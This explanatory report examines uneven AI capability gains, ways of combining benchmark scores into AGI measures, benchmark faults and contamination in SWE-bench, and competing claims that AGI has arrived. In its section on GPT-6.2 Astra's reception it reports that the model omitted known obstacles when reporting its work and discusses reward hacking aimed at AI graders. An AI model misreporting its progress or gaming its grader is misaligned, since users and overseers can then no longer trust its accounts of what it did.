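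ARC Prize could separate the model's effect from the harness's by running several companies' models on the same private games with retained reasoning alone, compaction alone, both, and neither. It could also test people under the Standard harness's conditions, with a different player taking over after every move and seeing only the notes and recent moves. If people then needed many more actions too, Astra's 62.7% would measure how well it works from notes more than how well it learns.

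## Why did the gains come out so uneven?

Practice on similar games may explain part of Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, and practice could also be a factor wherever models have improved much more at one task than at another. Researchers call this unevenness jagged intelligence, or jaggedness. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work, coined the term, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. In 2024 he contrasted language models with people, whose abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood.

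In the article's example, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. A few months earlier, models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Results like this have at least five possible explanations. Several can be true at once, so a good way to compare them is by the failures each one predicts.

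### Training on what a program can check

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argues that ordinary software automates tasks a programmer can specify, while trained neural networks automate tasks whose results someone can verify. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score for each one. Competition mathematics meets all three conditions, but advising someone whether to change careers meets none, because the person decides once, the outcome takes years and no program can score it.

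Karpathy thinks that for tasks like career advice, developers have to either rely on imitation or hope that skill learned elsewhere carries over. He therefore expects creative work, strategic work and tasks that need context and common sense to lag behind mathematics, code and puzzles with right answers, where he expects fast progress.

Since 2024, the gains have mostly come on tasks whose results can be checked. o1 improved greatly on contest problems, but OpenAI's raters did not prefer its early version for some writing tasks. METR's researchers found that none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful, although the best models could by then finish a week's worth of checkable work.

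But many of the best-known failures are on tasks that a program can check easily. A short script can generate a million letter-counting questions with their answers, and another can draw clocks or mazes. If an automatic check were enough, models would have mastered these tasks long before research mathematics. Verifiability also doesn't explain fluency, because chat models learned to write well from imitation and human ratings. It affects which skills developers can train by this method, but developers still choose which ones to train.

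### Where developers put their effort

Karpathy has since added a second factor, which a MarketNews summary of one of his interviews calls training attention. The summary attributes jaggedness to both factors. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* points out that the two are connected, because fields with automatic checks attract more training environments.

Developers have good reasons to favour tasks that have benchmarks or paying customers. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that a higher benchmark score can get a research paper accepted. Companies also tend to announce new models by citing the tests on which those models beat their rivals. Hardly anyone would buy a model to count letters, but programming has paying customers as well as benchmarks.

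If effort is the cause, a failure should disappear soon after it becomes famous, while similar failures persist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this pattern, since it solved the published Alice problem but not a variant with both an Alice and a Bob. Claude Opus 5 also fits, because it improved far more on ARC-AGI-3 than on the private Witness games.

Neither case is proof, since companies don't disclose their training data. The explanation is also hard to test, because anyone can attribute a success to hidden training afterwards, and nobody can refute that without figures for how much training each task received.

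Models have also improved at some tasks that developers had little reason to target, such as finding the mistakes in Epoch AI's furniture photographs. Either a developer trained on something similar, or improvements on other tasks carried over.

### Does training in mathematics carry over?

Verifiability and effort can explain the uneven gains only if skill carries over poorly from trained tasks to untrained ones. If training on mathematics improved everything equally, it would not matter much which tasks developers chose to train on.

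Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than models fine-tuned on written-out solutions.

Those models differed in many other ways, so the group also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two versions of one pretrained 14-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems. One version imitated correct solutions from a larger model. The other learned by GRPO, with a reward for the right final answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

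| Test | Subject | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
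| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised every score. Imitation brought almost the same gain on the AIME but weakened most abilities unrelated to mathematics. Yue and colleagues had found that imitating a stronger model can add abilities that reinforcement learning does not. Huan's result suggests that adding them this way can weaken other abilities.

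The group summarises the carry-over in one number:

transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the rise in score divided by the starting score, so tests with low starting scores count heavily. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 for transfer to other reasoning tasks, but nearly nine tenths of that comes from the planning test. Without that test, the figure would be about 15. The model trained by imitation gained just as much on the planning test. The starting model had no chat tuning, so part of the jump may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

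Training on mathematics raised the model's scores by 15 points in science and 11 in programming, but by less than three on medical questions and less than one on instruction-following. In this experiment, the training helped most with other work that needs careful steps.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation because it changes the model less. In mathematical answers, reinforcement learning mainly shifted the use of logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also shifted many words that had little to do with the task. One of their measurements supports this explanation only weakly. On tasks that need little reasoning, the model's internal representations shifted by almost the same amount on average (36.9 with reinforcement learning and 38.2 with imitation), yet the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%.

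### A model that solves only hard puzzles

A model can do well on its training data by learning a shortcut, a pattern that holds in that data but not in general. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in its training pictures of malignant lesions.

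Aatish Bhatia built a small language model to show how this kind of failure arises (*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, 2026). The model learned the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. Each solution is written as a sentence of tokens. The first 16 tokens give the starting board, each later token gives the tile to move, and a full stop marks the end. Bhatia used an ordinary algorithm to solve a million random boards, then trained the model from scratch to predict the next token in the resulting sentences.

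The model failed on only two of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements (16!/2).

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from completion. It made a few moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

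The cause was the choice of training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so a set of a million has roughly a 28% chance of including even one. The model had predicted a final move a million times, because every solution ends with one, but those moves came after a long series of others. Here it had to recognise a nearly finished board from the first 16 tokens. It had apparently learned a routine for scrambled boards without learning the aim of the puzzle.

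Large models make mistakes that look similar. Mitchell cites a study by Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to school maths problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. All the models in the study did substantially worse on problems with such details added. They may have learned to use every number in a school problem, since nearly every number in a textbook problem matters.

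The repair-shop question probably works the same way. Most written advice on whether to walk or drive 50 metres recommends walking, and hardly any of it is for someone who has to bring the car.

Unlike commercial models, Bhatia's model was tiny, imitated a single algorithm, and wrote no reasoning before its moves. A large model's training text also contains a huge number of easy tasks. So if the shortcut explanation is right, large models should fail only on easy tasks that are rare in that text, or that resemble a more common task with a different answer.

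Researchers can test this prediction by altering something familiar. Models miscounted the stripes and legs in Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, which supports the prediction. With text, a model that reasons for longer can detect that the usual answer doesn't fit, which may be why scores on SimpleBench's trick questions have doubled.

### Models that do not learn after release

Someone who tries to walk to the repair shop without the car will not make that mistake again, but a language model might, because its parameters normally stay fixed after release. It keeps a lesson only while the lesson is in its notes or in the text it is working on. In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world".

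If this causes failures, they should be most common in long jobs, where a person would improve with experience. In Project Vend, for example, Claudius went back to offering discount codes within days of announcing that it would end them.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to interpret. It scored much higher with a harness that kept its private reasoning, which shows how much a lack of memory can lower a model's score. But the results also show that a model can learn a new game within a single session without any change to its parameters.

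Frozen parameters probably mainly affect how long a weakness lasts, since a model that makes a mistake in March will still make it in June unless the developer updates it. They can't explain why a model gets a short question wrong the first time. They also don't explain unevenness, because a model's mathematical ability and its common sense are both frozen. Hassabis listed continual learning and jaggedness as separate problems.

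### Old skills and new ones

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers play board games well than to give them the perception and movement of a small child. He attributed the difference to evolution. Natural selection has refined vision and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without effort and can't explain how. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard.

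Moravec's observation correctly predicts that models will have trouble with pictures and spaces, as they did with the children's puzzles in BabyVision.

In a comment on the forum post *why ai is harder than we think*, a reader objects that chess and Go have finite boards and pieces, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended. If so, success at chess was a poor guide to whether machines would ever manage mathematics. The proofs of 2026 weaken this objection, because machines did go on to manage mathematics.

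Models also fail at letter counting and river-crossing puzzles, which don't fit Moravec's pattern because they don't depend on any ancient skill. Nor do ancient skills seem permanently out of reach. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%. Finally, evolution is better at explaining why people are so surprised when a model can't count blocks than at explaining what goes wrong inside the model.

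Mitchell gives a broader explanation in The Yale Review, which is that a language model learns passively by predicting text, while people seek out information, have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do. She takes language models' strange errors as evidence that their internal models of the world, if they have any, are unlike ours. She also cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

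Her account would help explain a mistake like the one about the repair shop, since nobody who has driven a car to a garage would make it. But it is little help in predicting which tasks will fail, and its description of passive learning applies mainly to pretraining. A model trained by reinforcement learning with tools takes actions and gets results. The failures Mitchell describes have also become less frequent in newer models, even though those models still have no bodies.

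### The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and users soon described it as brilliant at hard problems but poor at understanding what they wanted. These are opinions, largely from people who follow AI closely. thezvi collected many of them and found that most were negative.

People with very hard problems were often pleased with the model. One said it had finished a maths project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5, and another said it could prove things that Opus 5.5 could not. But nobody switched to it at Every, a company whose team of 30 tried it on their own work before release. The team called it a step back for writing and said it stopped too soon on long programming jobs. One user, however, found its writing much clearer than that of the leading Claude models.

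Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports complaints about unproductive loops and confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, and one user in thezvi's collection did say the model went from basically unusable to good after an update. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

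Test results only partly support the complaints. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness and 70.3% with the Standard harness, and it came first on Humanity's First Exam. But neither test measures how well a model interprets a vague request.

The model scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, credits much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asks permission before acting and doesn't leak personal data. This suggests that the model doesn't ignore what people want, although 37.6% is still a low score.

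However, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. These omissions make the work sound more complete than it is.

thezvi suspects that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user asked for it. This is a guess about OpenAI's training, but the mechanism is plausible. When a developer uses a model's judgement as the reward for open-ended work, training improves whatever that judge notices, and a report without obstacles may look better to it. DeepSeek had run into reward hacking of this kind with R1.

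Another, simpler possibility is that as models get better at reasoning, people give them larger tasks, which leave more room for misunderstanding. A model can then seem worse at following instructions even if that ability hasn't declined. In Huan's experiment, training raised the AIME score fourfold and left instruction-following almost unchanged.

### Which explanation fits which failure?

Verifiability best explains the largest contrast, between proving theorems and judging whether an idea is worth pursuing. The limited carry-over in Huan's experiment helps explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics and code has not closed that gap by itself. However, the experiment used a single 14-billion-parameter model, so it is limited evidence about the largest models.

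Shortcuts best explain the failures on altered puzzles, altered pictures and probably the repair shop. Researchers can produce these failures deliberately by changing one familiar detail, and Bhatia produced a similar one in a model whose training data is completely known. The evidence for the other explanations is less direct.

Models probably struggle with clocks, mazes and hidden blocks for several reasons. Moravec's observation predicts where these errors occur, while shortcuts and lost visual detail better explain how they happen. Frozen parameters matter most in long jobs such as running a shop.

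Weaknesses that are easy to check automatically, such as letter counting and clock reading, most likely lasted as long as they did because developers had other priorities. A developer could test this by training a model heavily on clocks and then trying it on pressure gauges and kitchen scales, which also have a pointer on a dial. If the model improved only on clocks, developers would have to find and fix such weaknesses one at a time.

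## What do these results say about measuring progress toward AGI?

If developers have to fix weaknesses one at a time, a model may for years be very good at most things and very bad at a few. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with at least a capable person's range of abilities, so anyone tracking progress toward it would have to decide how much those weaknesses should count.

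### How to combine uneven scores

Suppose a test covers ten abilities, and a model scores 100 on nine of them and 10 on the other. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten:

(9 × 100 + 10) / 10 = 91

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

(100⁹ × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 79

The minimum is the lowest score, 10. A model that scored 91 on every ability would get 91 by all three methods, so the methods give different results here only because the scores are uneven.

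The right method depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A decathlete can make up for a poor javelin throw in the sprint, but a driver can't make up for missing red lights by steering well. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts the methods into one family:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the scores, and p sets how much high scores can offset low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls far below zero, it approaches the lowest score.

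### "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into which mental skills tend to occur together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

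| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, which covers tasks such as summarising a draft the user had shown the model the day before. A single zero makes the geometric mean and the minimum of the scores zero. GPT-5 was therefore more than halfway to AGI by the arithmetic mean, but showed no progress over GPT-4 by the other two methods.

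Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 after replacing the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would give about 39. The geometric mean is not much use for a model with a zero, because it can move from 0 to 39 depending on the number chosen to replace the zero. It is also very sensitive just above zero. If GPT-5's memory score rose to three points out of ten, its total would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

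To avoid choosing one method, Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati supports this approach by noting that 24 is closer than 57 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This evidence is weak because two unrelated scales can produce similar numbers by chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead. A model with 90 points and no lasting memory would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. If storing new memories counted for 25% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 47.5. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly argues that the list of abilities comes from an established theory that the framework's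 supporters can't revise, but that they still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and how to combine the results.

The total also leaves out any progress beyond full marks in a subject. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a model that proves a famous conjecture can't score higher. This fits a definition based on a well-educated adult, but it makes the total a poor record of what the best models have achieved since.

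*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties and keeping the results separate instead of combining them into a total. A system might fall below the human median on some faculties, exceed it on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Separate results would make a serious weakness much harder to miss. But each faculty still needs one score, so in the perception score, a model's good image captions could offset its failure at mazes.

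### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum and no list of required abilities. It combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into one number per model, using a method first developed for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

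C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A program estimates all three from the scores, and Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, so a model with a capability of 150 should score about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

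Under the formula, a more capable model should do better on every benchmark. If a model does well on a hard benchmark and badly on an easy one, the program finds a compromise value of C and treats the differences as noise. Those differences are the main result for anyone interested in jaggedness. Epoch AI itself calls the assumption that one number can capture a model's abilities "over-simplified".

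A model's index score also depends little on whether it gets very easy questions right every time. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability and that Epoch prefers benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. To be included in the index, a model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. One number describes people fairly well because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. As Mitchell points out in The Yale Review, skill at one task is a much poorer guide to skill at similar tasks in models than in people. But a model that beats another on many benchmarks will often beat it on the next one too. The index is probably good at ranking models overall and poor at predicting whether the top one can run a shop. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions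 for fields such as software and mathematics, which restore some of the detail that a single number leaves out.

### Tests made from failures

Any combined score depends on the tests behind it, which the choice of questions can distort. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard detects improvement only near that level of difficulty. Designers therefore often look for questions that current models fail, as Google DeepMind did for Humanity's First Exam.

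Suppose a model always answers 9,500 of 10,000 everyday questions correctly and gets each of the other 500 right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%. A test designer asks every question once and keeps the roughly 250 the model gets wrong. These all come from the 500 difficult questions, so the model scores about 50% on the new test.

Suppose another company releases a model that is equally good overall but has trouble with a different 500 questions, chosen at random. Only about 5% of the test questions will be hard for it, so it will score about 97.5%. The test understates the old model's ability and makes the new one look far better, although they are equally accurate on everyday questions.

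Such a test is still useful for finding faults and for checking whether developers have fixed them. To estimate how often a user will run into a fault, researchers need a random sample of the questions people ask.

### The SWE-bench audits

Public tests can go wrong in other ways, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems it published in 2024. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems.

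OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a program that worked perfectly under another name failed.
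- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One problem described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

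But GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the faulty problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its chain of thought which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the human programmers' solution. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. This is called contamination, where a test's questions or answers have entered a model's training data.

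A score of 80.9% could be too low because of faulty tests or too high because of contamination. Most of the rise from GPT-4o's 33.2% is probably real, since models also improved greatly on METR's separate tasks over the same period, but the last few points can't be interpreted.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. A review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed faults in 200, while a review by five engineers per task found faults in 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

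The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is partly because some tests accepted incomplete solutions, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. Models may also have guessed or remembered requirements that the tasks didn't state.

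OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but outsiders can check its examples because the problems are public. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest detecting contamination by rewording questions or using similar new ones, as researchers did with the Alice problem. OpenAI favours new tests that experienced developers write specifically for models. Keeping such tests private would protect them from contamination but make it harder for outsiders to find faults like "get_annotation".

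### Is Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

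Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defines AGI in his newsletter One Useful Thing as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs as a whole. In November 2026 he judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

Mollick's evidence comes from a few large tasks. Fable turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console without public instructions. It also planned a business that would tell equipment sellers about local park and water projects, and collected public records from 201 local governments for its first issues. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this plan, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

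Mollick also asked Fable for original research. It found that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. He thought the design was clever and the paper was close to a real contribution. But the paper was 182 pages long, the model had not registered its methods in advance as he had asked, and nobody has fully checked the results.

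Mollick says that jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", and that the problems he noticed were mostly of taste and judgement. He had to reject a dull course website and then a childish one before Fable produced a good version. His experience is useful evidence about large creative tasks, but it can't show that simple errors have disappeared. On Humanity's First Exam, Fable 5.2 was right every time on only 73.7% of the easy question families, and someone who tries each task once is unlikely to notice such inconsistency.

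He had already used the term "Jagged AGI" for o3 and Gemini 2.5 in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved greatly since then but still fit the label, so it is too broad to track progress.

### Does unreliability rule out the label?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, says that AGI has not arrived. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that "AGI" originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. High benchmark scores can't establish such competence, the paper argues, because developers can train for the tests and models remain brittle outside them.

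The history of SWE-bench supports their objection to benchmarks. Their treatment of mathematics has held up less well. They attribute solutions to isolated Erdős problems mainly to fast recombination of known techniques, but models have since produced the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the right answer can come from the wrong process. In one experiment, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. The researchers compare the models to pigeons that learned to recognise people in new photographs without understanding what a person is. A difference in process matters if it changes behaviour somewhere, as it did when the evidence was thin. If it never did, it would be hard to see why it should count against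 a model's competence.

Their case for reliability needs a threshold for how much failure is acceptable. If any failure on an easy task ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't qualify either, since the human raters on Humanity's First Exam got about 9% of the questions wrong. Under the test Marcus himself proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, success on eight of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality, even if a model failed the other two completely.

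### Is human difficulty the wrong yardstick?

Others object to judging machines by what people find easy. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first popularised the idea of AGI, says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "the human level is an arbitrary point." Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they were general, even though they were not very good.

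That is a coherent use of the word, but it makes AGI useless as a milestone, since every later model already qualifies. Goertzel's remark doesn't imply that AGI has arrived either. He told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

How hard a task is for humans matters in practice because people use it to decide what to delegate to a machine, even if it is an arbitrary measure of the machine's intelligence in the abstract. Judging by Vafa and colleagues' survey, an employer who sees a model prove a theorem will tend to trust it with the invoices. People often aren't looking for mistakes when a model gets an easy task wrong.

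People's abilities are uneven too, and requiring strength in all of them would exclude most people. If ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. Abilities actually tend to go together, so the share is higher, but still far from everyone. This is a good reason not to require a model to match people on every test. It is a weaker reason to ignore large gaps, because a mathematician who could prove theorems but not count the mugs in a picture would be very unusual.

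Human weaknesses also differ from person to person, so colleagues can catch one another's mistakes. If a company runs 100 copies of a model instead of hiring 100 clerks, every copy has the same weaknesses.

### When a rare slip matters

How much a rare error matters depends mostly on whether it can be caught or undone. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day without supervision, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of doing irreversible damage, such as paying the wrong supplier. The agent has an 82% chance of getting through a day without such damage, but only a 37% chance of getting through a five-day week. If a safeguard stops 95% of the harmful actions, the chance for the week rises to 95%. For this kind of work, Marcus and his co-authors are right to treat reliability as central.

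Slips matter much less if a person or a program checks the result before anyone uses it, as Lean does with proofs.

The checker has to be very good, though. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If 200 of 10,000 attempts are correct, it will accept those 200 and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers will be wrong. A lenient software test can also accept wrong answers. And if checking takes longer than anyone can spare, as with Mollick's 182-page paper, the user has to rely on the model again.

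### What a report of progress should state

No single number can cover both of these situations. A useful report would give at least six things:

- Ceiling: the hardest tasks the model solved, how many attempts it had, and who or what checked the results.
- Floor: how often it succeeded on every one of several attempts at easy tasks, with the worst groups of tasks listed separately.
- Breadth: a score for each kind of work, all from the same model. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, shouldn't count towards Astra's range, because a different model found it, as AGI Society notes.
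- Harness: the tools, memory and human help the model had. Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to interpret without this.
- Cost: the price of a usable result, including failures and checking. If an attempt costs $5, succeeds one time in four and takes $25 of an expert's time to check, each success costs $120 on average, of which $100 is for checking.
- Human baseline: who took the test, how many people there were, and what time, tools and practice they had. An expert working on familiar code sets a very different standard from a volunteer trying a game for the first time.
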